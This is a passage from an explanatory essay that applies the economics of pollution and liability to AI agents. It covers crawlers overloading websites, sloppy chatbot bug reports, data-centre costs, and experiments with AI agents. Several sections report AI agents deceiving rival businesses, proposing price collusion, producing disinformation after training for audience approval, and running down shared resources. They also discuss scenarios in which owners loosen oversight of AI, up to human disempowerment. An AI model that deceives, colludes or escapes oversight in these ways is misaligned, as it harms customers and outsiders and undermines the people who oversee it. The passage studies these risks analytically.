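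Joint liability protects victims better, but it doesn't always make firms more careful. Suppose two owners each do $225,000 of damage that grows with every ton. One is bankrupt and the other has $250,000. For $50,000, the solvent owner could halve the damage he does. If he pays only for his own damage, this cuts his bill by $112,500. If he is liable for everything, he owes $450,000 without the improvement and $337,500 with it. He would lose everything either way, so he doesn't make the improvement. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz showed in 1990 that neither rule is always better when some firms may be unable to pay.

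A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause can have too little reason to prevent it, even when it is the only polluter. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a tank has a 10% chance of leaking and doing $1 million of damage, and a $50,000 lining would prevent it. The expected damage is $100,000, so the lining is worth buying. An owner with $1 million would buy it, but an owner with only $300,000 can't lose more than that, so his expected loss is $30,000 and he leaves the tank unlined. He also has little reason to insure, because he would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

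Companies can create this problem deliberately by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries spent less on reducing pollution. The Hamm judges, by contrast, treated the emissions of RWE's subsidiaries as RWE's own because it controlled them.

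Governments can also require firms to carry insurance or post a bond before they start. When Texas tightened such a rule for oil and gas producers, Judson Boomhower found that many small firms left the business and environmental damage fell. An insurer that could inspect the tank would charge the owner with $300,000 about $100,000 to insure it without the lining and almost nothing with it, so he would buy the lining.

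### Charging everyone for the whole river

Neither liability nor an ordinary pollution tax works well when an inspector can measure only the total pollution, as when fertiliser drains from hundreds of fields into one river. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every polluter for that total, at a rate per unit equal to the full damage done by one more unit.

Suppose five mills each release 10 tons a day, and each ton does $20 of harm to the town. Removing the first ton costs a mill $4, the second $8, and so on up to $40 for the tenth. Each mill should therefore remove five tons, since the fifth costs as much to remove as the harm it prevents. If the town measures the total and splits the damage bill equally, a mill saves only $4 for each ton it removes, while the other four share the remaining $16 in savings, so it removes one ton at most.

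Under Segerson's charge, each mill pays $20 for every ton in the river, whoever released it. An owner can't control his rivals' tons, but each ton he removes cuts his own bill by the full $20. So he removes five, as he would under an ordinary tax. The river then carries 25 tons, which do $500 of damage. Each of the five mills pays $500, so the town collects $2,500.

The authority has to collect five times the damage because each of the five mills must pay for the full harm done by its own last ton. With 1,000 farms, it would collect 1,000 times the damage, and a small farm could get a bill for the damage to the whole river that it couldn't pay, which is Shavell's problem again. Segerson's scheme addresses this by letting the authority charge only for pollution above a target. If the target is 25 tons and the mills' total stays within it, no mill pays anything. The authority can also pay the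 mills when the total falls below the target.

Such a charge makes all the mills bear a loss when outsiders are harmed, so they now have a reason to agree to pollute less. They may even agree to cut pollution too far. A ton removed by any mill saves the five of them $100 between them, so if they plan together they will remove every ton, including those that cost $40 to remove and would have done only $20 of harm. A charge that applies only above 25 tons, with no reward for going lower, removes the incentive to cut too far.

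Laboratory tests support much of this. Participants play firms that earn more by polluting more, and the experimenter charges them according to the group's total. John Spraggon found in 2002 that per-unit charges brought groups close to the target on average, while fining everyone a fixed amount when the group missed the target worked less well. Under a fixed fine, a mill owner who expects the others to do nothing has no reason to cut his pollution, because he can't reach the target alone. Each of the four owners by the lake is in a similar position.

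In an experiment published in 2004 by Gregory Poe and colleagues, when participants could talk to one another, groups that could earn payments for polluting less than the target cut pollution well below it. In a 2005 experiment by François Cochard and colleagues, participants' pollution also hurt one another. Charging them when pollution exceeded the target worked very well, but also paying them when it fell below the target left people worse off overall than having no policy.

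Real farmers may not respond as students do in an hour-long computer experiment, and no government seems to have adopted the full scheme, though Florida has come fairly close. Farmers south of Lake Okeechobee could earn credits against a land tax if the phosphorus leaving the whole area fell by more than a quarter. They also had to follow approved farming practices, so it is hard to say how much the group incentive achieved.

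### Contributions too small to notice

An owner may still feel he did nothing wrong if his waste changed nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined 1,000 torturers who each used to put a different victim in agony by turning a dial 1,000 times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns each of the 1,000 victims' dials once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

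Shelly Kagan objected in 2011 that we don't need a special principle about groups. If no turn of the dial ever made a difference, 1,000 turns couldn't add up to agony, so some turns must matter. A torturer who doesn't know which turns matter should count the average harm per turn, much as a polluter should count the expected harm from one more ton.

This seems right for carbon dioxide. It doesn't settle the case of the lake, because the four owners know that the total is 160 tons and that no single plant can bring it below 100. Under Kagan's reasoning, none of them has a reason to stop, while under Parfit's, all four can be blamed. But Parfit held responsible the smallest group whose restraint would have prevented the harm. Any two of the four plants form such a group, and there is no basis for choosing one pair over another. Perhaps the owners owed the village an arrangement, such as two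 of them stopping their waste and all four sharing the $200,000 cost, at $50,000 each.

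## Do AI agents already shift costs onto people?

What happens to the lake with four plants is much like what can happen to a website. Suppose a small site can answer 100 requests a second, and its readers make 20. Four AI companies each send another 30 a second to copy its pages, which brings the total to 140 and takes the site offline. If only one company stops, the total is still 110, more than the site can answer. The readers lose the site, and the volunteers who run it have to pay for a bigger server.

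A crawler copies the pages by following links from one to the next and saving what it finds. Most crawlers are not AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on behalf of a person or firm, its deployer. In the real cases, crawlers, data centres and people using chatbots cause most of the costs to outsiders, so these cases are evidence more about AI companies and their customers than about agents. Many of the experiments test agents, but those agents often harm only one another.

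### Crawlers that overload websites

AI companies use crawlers to collect text and images from the web for training their models. In March 2025 Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, published a complaint about these crawlers titled "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face". He wrote that in some weeks he did nothing but fend them off. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source projects have the same trouble and can't realistically sue. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that crawlers accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline.

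The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has better figures than most. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) dates the surge in demand to the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. *Mining the commons*, a commentary on how AI companies use Wikipedia, reports a 50% rise in bandwidth for such downloads since January 2024. Techdirt cites Wikimedia's estimate that bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures are right, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much of that traffic as a person's.

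*Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides by Wikimedia's engineers for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, explains how crawler traffic differs from human traffic. Most people read popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from cached copies with little computing work. A crawler requests every page, including ones that hardly anyone reads, and requests for those are more likely to reach the main data centres.

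The crawlers' owners could avoid much of this at little cost, because Wikipedia offers its contents as bulk downloads, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out. But a company that already has a crawler would have to write extra software to use them, and the saving would go mostly to Wikimedia. The company is in the same position as the mill owner deciding whether to install a filter, though the software would cost much less.

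This harm doesn't depend on collusion, or even on rivalry. An extra request costs the company that sends it almost nothing, so it would probably send just as many if its rivals never reacted. More rivals just mean more crawlers. Part of the harm falls on the AI companies themselves, because they all need websites to copy, and *Mining the commons* notes that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others now pay Wikimedia for access. A small code site has much less to offer them, and its losses fall on its volunteers and readers, who are outsiders.

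Some crawling is useful, however, and a site that blocks every crawler blocks the useful ones too. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, accepts that AI bots can take sites offline, but points out that journalists, archivists and price-comparison services also depend on automated access.

In October 2026, Wikimedia complained that AI agents it linked to OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its platforms, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The requests included hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia thinks the load may have contributed to a partial failure of that service in May. OpenAI replied that it had so far found no direct evidence of this and was still investigating, according to a second Ukrainian report, InternetUA's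 *Виснажують сервери й крадуть дані* (2026). If Wikimedia is right, AI agents have already pushed a cost onto outsiders, but these agents all belonged to one company, so the case isn't evidence of how competing firms' agents behave.

### Reports and articles that volunteers must check

Chatbots have also made it easy to create extra work for other people. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data. His project used to pay people who reported security flaws. During 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, and many of the rest were plausible nonsense written by chatbots. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

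Suppose it costs $1 to generate a report, and one report in 50 earns a reward of $500. A sender gains $9 on average from each report, so he sends as many as he can. If a volunteer needs two hours to check each report, volunteers spend 100 hours for every real flaw they confirm. The sender would do this even if he were the only one, but a hundred senders could use up all the volunteers' time. Ending the reward removes the motive, but it also discourages honest researchers.

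Better AI should reduce this burden, since the trouble comes from incorrect reports. In 2025, curl's developers fixed dozens of bugs that a researcher had found with the help of AI tools. But even correct reports take time to deal with, and the volunteers can't control how many arrive.

Wikipedia's editors have had a similar problem with drafts. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* describes large numbers of machine-written articles, some gibberish and others convincing but full of invented facts. People rather than agents submitted many of these drafts, and even when an agent acts, its deployer may have influenced what it does. For example, after Wikipedia banned one AI agent, the agent published a complaint about its treatment. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the man who ran it admitted he "might have suggested"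 that it write about the experience.

Economists have begun to treat such text as pollution. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, built a model in which producers can make good or bad content and readers can pay to check what they read. AI replaces people in making bad content, but good content still needs experts, so cheaper AI lowers the cost of bad content more. Each check also makes the signs of quality more reliable for everyone else, but readers ignore that benefit and check too little. Zhang and Zhang conclude that cheaper AI increases bad content and leaves society worse off.

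The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about experts. If AI also made careful work much easier, good content might gain as much as bad, and AI could do some of the checking. The model contains no measurements that would settle this. It does fit Wikipedia fairly well, because a few volunteers do the checking and millions of readers benefit.

### Data centres and household electricity bills

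AI also runs on electricity, and many people fear that data centres are raising their bills. *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, says it is hard to determine how much households pay towards data centres or benefit from them.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a region's power stations and lines cost $100 million a year, and its customers use a million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour costs $100. A data centre then uses 250,000 more megawatt-hours a year, and everyone, including the data centre, pays the same rate. If supplying it adds $10 million a year to the costs, the rate falls to $88, because the data centre helps pay for lines the region already had. If supplying it adds $50 million, the rate rises to $120.

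The American evidence fits both stories. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, D.C., was running out of the spare capacity that had kept prices down elsewhere. It holds auctions to secure enough power stations for later years. In 2024 the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the new total to data centres.

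Much of the PJM money went to power stations that already existed, which is a transfer through prices, like the higher wages when a sixth mill opens. It may still be unfair to a household that struggles to pay. New lines and power stations are different because they use up steel and labour. In the example, the data centre's owner might decide the site wasn't worth it if he had to pay the full $50 million himself, but he builds when households pay part of it. If a power station burns more gas to supply him, the people downwind also breathe more exhaust, whatever happens to their bills.

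Competition probably makes AI companies build data centers faster. But the data centers' owners decide where to build them, and regulators decide who pays for the power lines, so household electricity bills are poor evidence about how AI agents behave.

### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou tested whether an AI system becomes less honest when its makers train it to win customers, votes or attention. They used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories.

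A model wrote two texts about each product, candidate or story. Another AI system, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the text that most of this audience preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, a third AI system checked what the models wrote about 1,024 new items per task for falsehoods and other harmful content.

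The headline results sound alarming. A gain of 7.5% in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a gain of 6.3% in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. But the "sales" are head-to-head choices, so 6.3% means that a trained model's pitch beat the untrained one about 56 times in 100. And most of the harmful content was rare to begin with. These are the shares of messages with each fault, before training and after text feedback:

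| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in a campaign statement | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a social-media post | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

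The 188.6% rise in false posts is Qwen's, from about 17 out of 1,024 to 49. Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57, so after training it wrote only slightly more of them than Qwen. The headline result for elections also combines the two models, using Llama's 4.9% gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric again became more common, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The first two results therefore seem fairly solid, while the others depend on the audience.

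Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the watch's description did not mention. Another changed a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. Even small errors could mislead many people if a company published millions of messages.

It is less clear that rivalry caused the dishonesty. During training, the two competing messages came from the same model, much as a monopolist might test two drafts of an advertisement. El and Zou's experiment shows what can happen when someone trains a model for approval, but it had no version without a competing message. To test rivalry, they could have trained one seller on whether customers bought anything, and compared it with sellers that faced one, three or nine rivals. If the lone seller became just as dishonest, the number of rivals would not be the explanation. Rivalry might still matter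 earlier, by pushing firms to train their models this way.

The simulated customers also never received the products, so they had no chance to discover the silicone, return the case and buy elsewhere. Real customers have that chance, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish invented facts. They tested the Llama pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the test measured only whether the pitch appealed to them. Misled buyers are parties to the sale, however. People who never read a false campaign statement but have to live with the election result best fit the definition of outsiders.

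### Two firms that exploit the same shopper

Firms can also harm people through the AI agents that those people use. An AI agent shopping for someone may favour products near the top of the list. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half 77% of the time. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what happens when an online shop and its sellers can each exploit this tendency.

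The shop chose whether to rank six products by quality, by how much the sellers paid, or by a mixture of the two. Each seller decided how much to pay and how heavily to load its description with phrases that sway an AI shopper. The shop and the sellers were simple programs that learned by trial and error which choices earned them most. The shopper was a formula that weighed quality and price but gave much more weight to a product's position in the ranking.

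Shoppers' gains, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37.1% compared with an honest market when both the shop and the sellers learned, and by 27.0% when only the shop learned. When only the sellers learned and the shop ranked by quality, shoppers' gains rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers made more profit per sale and put more effort into their descriptions. Adding the two separate effects would give a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned. The shop sold the best positions to whoever paid most, and persuasive descriptions worked best in those positions. The worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

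Affonso calls this tacit collusion, but he also says that neither side reacts to the other or even knows what the other is doing. That makes it independent choice in the sense used for the five mills. The sellers' profits fell too, so part of the harm fell on them, although the shoppers had no say.

The result depends on the shopper's weakness. When the shopper considered only quality and price, the extra harm from both sides learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Better shopping agents might therefore solve much of the problem without any change in the firms. Until then, the shop has most of the power to prevent the harm. In runs where Affonso kept the ranking rule fixed, the sellers' tricks did no harm on average as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking.

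### When AI agents harm one another

In most experiments with several AI agents, the agents share a resource, as fishing boats share a fish stock. In GovSim, a 2024 test, most groups of agents failed to preserve the resource. The models tested are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared store of electricity. Each agent ran a household that had spare solar power by day and needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours from the store at night, or 11 for all four. The store refilled fastest when half full, following a formula used for fish stocks. The agents could not talk to each other. Each was told to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce what the store would hold for everyone later.

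When the store could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more a day, the agents kept it in good condition. When it could replace at most 9.17, all three models tested ran it down to an average of 39% to 58% below its best level. By simple arithmetic, they could have prevented this by cutting their night-time use by about 5%.

Selfishness alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players would preserve the store if they valued each day's supply 5% less than the previous day's. If they valued it 10% less, they would run the store down by 58%, about as badly as the worst model. The team concludes that the agents behaved as if they were impatient. But nobody told the agents how long the experiment would last, and a patient player who thought each day had a 10% chance of being the last would also discount by 10% a day. The agents may instead have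 expected the experiment to end soon.

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They told three models to be either selfish or public-spirited, then had them write strategies for simple games and turn each strategy into a program. In one game, players could pay into a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In another, everyone benefited if at least half the players contributed to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvested a resource that regrew. A simulated population of 512 users then chose which model and instruction to use, and tended to copy users who earned more.

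| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best. The larger groups did far worse in every game, partly because of the games' rules. A player who pays $1 into the fund gets back 50 cents in a group of four, but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. The same thing happens when more boats enter a fishery.

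The simulated users in these games switched to selfish instructions because those earned more, and no agent became greedier by itself. Price competition works in much the same way when it drives a mill that installs a filter out of business. The most useful lesson for deployers is probably that a firm can give its own agent responsible instructions and then lose business to firms that don't. Players in these games could not talk, build a reputation or punish one another, and groups of people do much better when they can talk.

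In another set of experiments, Vending-Bench Arena by the company Andon Labs, several AI agents, usually four, run rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Each starts with $500 and tries to make a profit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 of these emails, sent by agents built on 13 models. It classes an email as misaligned if it contains a false claim, a threat, manipulation or an attempt to coordinate prices.

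By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. About 65% of those contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion, or under 3% of all emails. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, invited a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water to keep everyone's profits healthy. If rivals accepted such an offer, the simulated customers would pay higher prices.

It is hard to say how many of the false claims were lies. Most were about past payments or deliveries, and the agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records. In 73% of those cases, they had looked at the records within the past simulated day and still made the false claim. Li and colleagues could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and their main method found no stated intention to deceive in any of the summaries. Such summaries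 can leave things out, so this doesn't prove that the agents were honest. A firm that received a false claim about a payment would lose time or money whether or not the agent meant to deceive it.

Agents were more likely to send a rival a misaligned email when their stock was low or after that rival had sent them one. Their instructions neither told them to deceive anyone nor prohibited it. But the immediate victims were other vending businesses, and the study measured the content of the agents' emails, not customers' losses.

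### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of competing AI agents in a setting where the agents can profit at the expense of someone who takes no part. Affonso's simulation comes closest. The harm to shoppers was 17.3% with four sellers, 37.1% with six and 20.4% with 36, so it did not consistently rise with the number of sellers. But his sellers were simple learning programs, not language models, and they harmed customers rather than outsiders.

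Researchers could adapt the vaccine experiment that Ziegler and colleagues ran on people. Several AI agents would sell the same product for separate deployers, and every sale would cancel part of a real donation to someone outside the market. Each agent could pay a little to prevent this harm. The researchers would run the market with one, two, four and ten agents. They would give every agent the same instruction to make a profit and mention the donation only as a fact about the market.

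They would also need a version in which one agent's restraint saves part of the donation, and another in which a rival always makes the sale instead. If an agent working alone did as much harm as each agent in a group of ten, the likely cause would be the instruction to make a profit. If agents held back when this saved part of the donation, but stopped holding back when a rival would make the sale anyway, they would be behaving much like the people in the vaccine experiment.

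## How far does the comparison between firms and AI agents hold?

Until somebody runs that market with one, two, four and ten agents, the case for expecting harm from competing AI agents rests mostly on what competing firms have done. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents that serve separate deployers will find profitable actions whose costs fall on people outside the deal.
2. Each agent and its deployer will bear little of that cost.
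3. Deployers who hold back will lose ground to those who don't.
4. None of this needs an agreement.
5. So disagreement among AI agents does not by itself protect people.

AI agents with different owners might keep one another in check to some extent, as some people hope. If one mill's agent dumps waste illegally, a rival's agent gains by reporting it. Agents that compete may also be less likely to join a plot against people. But if a mill pollutes lawfully, its rivals have nothing to report, and they are probably polluting lawfully too.

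### Testing the premises

An agent that searches thousands of ways to make money will surely find some that hurt outsiders. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Each system does its job, but restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner even though tables are empty. Crawlers that overload small websites are a real example.

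The same search will also find savings that help everyone. For example, an agent would probably have bought the smoke-saving equipment that Pigou's factory owners neglected. But an agent that looks only at its deployer's accounts has no reason to prefer such savings to ones that harm outsiders, so the first premise still seems to hold.

The second premise is close to the definition of an externality. It fails only if a court, a tax or an angry customer makes the deployer bear the cost, and that requires someone to find out whose agent caused it.

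The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a firm in the example market could avoid all harm to outsiders for only 20 cents a unit. Under price competition, it would still lose every customer, like the firm with the filter. But if four firms compete on quantity, its profit would fall only from 400 to about 394, so some deployers could accept slightly lower profits to avoid harming outsiders.

However, the conclusion doesn't depend on the third premise, since a crawler can overload a website whether or not it has rivals. The premise matters because it determines whether a well-meaning deployer can do much good alone.

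The fourth is the best supported, because the arithmetic of the example market is the same whether a person or a program decides how much to produce.

So the argument works, but it doesn't show that AI agents will do more harm than firms already do, or that the harm will be serious.

### Would faithful agents let their owners come to harm?

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drew a much stronger conclusion in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He imagined companies run by software outcompeting the rest, trading more and more with each other, and eventually using up the farmland, water and air that people need to survive. He blamed competitive pressure, because the outcome would be the same whichever company automated first.

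Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, asked in the comments how the owners could end up so badly off. He argued that if each company's software serves its shareholders and food is running short, the software should work as hard at getting them food as at building factories.

Critch replied that the boards would loosen their own control. At first the software would consult the directors often, but this would slow the company down. Suppose the software can close 50 deals a day by itself, or ten if the directors review each one, and a deal earns $100. Reviewing then costs the company $4,000 a day, which it may not be able to afford once its rivals have stopped reviewing deals. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law makes agreement harder.

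Christiano thought this described unfaithful software, and that engineers need to fix software that drifts from what its owners want whenever they stop checking. He also argued that sparing people costs very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, and one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point.

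Critch accepted that the long-run loss was tiny, but worried that in the early years, companies or whole cultures without scruples might pull ahead through a series of advantages, each too small for a regulator to notice.

Christiano's figures concern what owners do with their profits, but taking care during production raises the product's price. Under fierce price competition, even an extra 20 cents can put a firm out of business if its competitors don't pay it too. A law that made every firm pay the 20 cents would cost buyers about 20 in total and save outsiders almost 4,000. When care costs this little, people could probably afford a rule requiring it, but firms may still not take care without one.

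Christiano's question also has more force for people who own the companies than for people who own nothing. Recall that a mill's last ton of the day earns its owner $5 and costs the town $20. Suppose each mill has an agent that is perfectly faithful to its owners:

| Who owns the mills | Owners' gain from one mill's last ton | Owners' share of the damage | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who live elsewhere | $5 | $0 | Makes it |
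| A different fifth of the town owns each mill | $5 | $4 | Makes it |
| Every resident owns an equal part of all five | $5 | $20 | Stops |

When a different fifth of the town owns each mill, all five agents make the ton, and each group of owners gains $5 and loses $20. This is the failed bargain that Critch had in mind. All the owners would benefit from an agreement not to make the ton, and capable agents might well arrange one. When the owners live elsewhere, the town pays to clean its water and the owners lose nothing. Their agents already serve them perfectly by making the ton, so they have no reason to agree to stop.

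Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, expected governments to step in. Faithful AI advisers would warn political leaders that the leaders were about to die along with everyone else, and a few large powers could then force companies to slow down. He thought leaders would treat this more like avoiding a nuclear war than like limiting climate change. That seems right for a disaster that would kill the leaders too, but it is less reassuring about harm to foreigners or poor people, which is much more like climate change.

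By 2024 Critch had another answer to Christiano, which was that some owners would tolerate an economy that gradually stopped serving humans. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expected between 1% and 10% of people to do so, some because they were selfish or short-sighted and others because they thought AI ought to replace humanity. Obedient AI doesn't solve this problem, because it would obey these people too. He put the chance of human extinction by this route at 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that people lose control of an early system. These are his own estimates, based partly on conversations with colleagues, and nobody has a good way to check them.

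The two men disagreed less about remedies than this might suggest. Critch's 2021 post treats giving agents better aims and easing the competition between them as complementary. He agreed with another commenter that the story would stop being plausible if either problem became much smaller.

### Where agents may be harder to restrain

Trivedi and colleagues say companies can change an AI system within days, while laws, skills and customs take weeks, months or years to catch up. Agents can also spread mistakes faster than people do. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent that misreads it repeats the mistake in every order the page affects until somebody notices, perhaps 40 orders later.

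Speed can also help, because a company can correct or switch off a faulty agent in an afternoon, whereas replacing a thousand dirty furnaces takes years. Regulators can also use AI to watch for problems, if someone funds the monitoring. Speed is most dangerous where the harm is quick and permanent, as when a month of waste kills all the fish in a river.

Copying an agent costs little more than the computing power to run it, while a human expert needs years of training. The fishery example shows what this could do. If a boat cost 2 a year to run instead of 20, open access would attract 98 boats instead of 80. The stock would fall from 20% of its unfished size to 2%, and the yearly catch from 1,600 to 196. With the same drop in boat costs, a sole owner would use 49 boats, keep the stock at 51%, and make a yearly profit of 2,401 instead of 1,600. So cheap copies are a danger mainly where nobody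 limits how many can use the resource.

AI agents also have no bodies that need clean air or water. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank of sewage so badly that members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms beside it, and within weeks they passed a law to pay for London's new sewers. An AI agent would not have that physical reason to act. Companies don't have bodies either, though, and many mill owners have avoided their own pollution by living upwind of their mills. As long as people own the agents and write the laws, those in charge still need clean air and water. The difference would become serious if agents came to control resources without answering to anyone.

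In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more concerned that people could lose their leverage. They argue that economies and governments have served people tolerably well largely because they depended on people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for people's work, and consumer spending equals around 70% of output. If a government gets $80 of every $100 it raises from taxes on wages, a strike by half the workforce costs it $40 of that $100. If AI companies later pay $90 of every $100, the same strike costs it $5.

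Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners have little power to strike, yet governments look after them because they vote. Voting can apparently still protect people who have lost their economic leverage, at least where institutions are strong and most other voters still work.

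Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and that they leave out organised resistance and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that people would fight back, but whether they win may depend on how early they start, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers.

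### Where agents may be easier to restrain

An AI developer can try to shape a model's values before the model starts work, which a company can't do with a new manager. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) states that the company wants its model to help society as well as the people it works for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), the document also forbids the model to "kill or disempower" humanity.

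Such training could matter a great deal for large, obvious harms. It is less clear whether a well-trained agent should send one more request to a busy website when doing so costs other people a fraction of a cent. A deployer who wants a less scrupulous agent may also choose a different model, as the simulated users in the study by Willis and colleagues did when selfish instructions earned them more.

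Developers can test an agent thousands of times before releasing it, which nobody can do with a manager. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that most tests use a fixed setting that doesn't respond to the agent. The website in our example can answer 100 requests a second and gets 20 from its readers. A tester who adds one crawler sending 30 a second sees a total of 50 and finds no problem. A second company's crawler brings the total to 80, which the site can still handle. A third brings it to 110 and the site goes down, even though all three crawlers passed their tests.

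An agent's actions can also leave a complete record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that nobody can charge an actor for a harm without tracing it to that actor, which is often impossible when a river is full of mixed waste. Good logs would remove much of this difficulty, but the deployer usually holds them and has little reason to show them to a victim. Records also don't settle every case, as the example of the lake with four plants showed.

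Finally, many agents may be copies of one model. Suppose five copies of one agent run the five fishing boats, and each expects the others to decide as it does. Each then sees only two possible outcomes: all the boats go out, which leaves each $50 worse off, or all stay in port. So they stay. But in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of the same model still ran down their shared store of electricity. This reasoning would also help only with a shared loss. Five copies running the mills could reason the same way and still decide against filters.

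Copies that act together could also raise prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard and tend to make mistakes, and that AI agents may be much better at it. Critics reply that the experiments behind this claim are artificial, and that real markets often have more firms and change faster. If the claim is right, agents that compete less might pollute less, since a cartel sells less, but their customers would pay higher prices.

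### What held firms back before

An owner who wanted to dump waste illegally used to need somebody to drive the lorry. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that American law makes use of this dependence on employees. Employees have no duty to obey an unlawful order and can't escape liability by saying that their boss gave it. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duties to it, and a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

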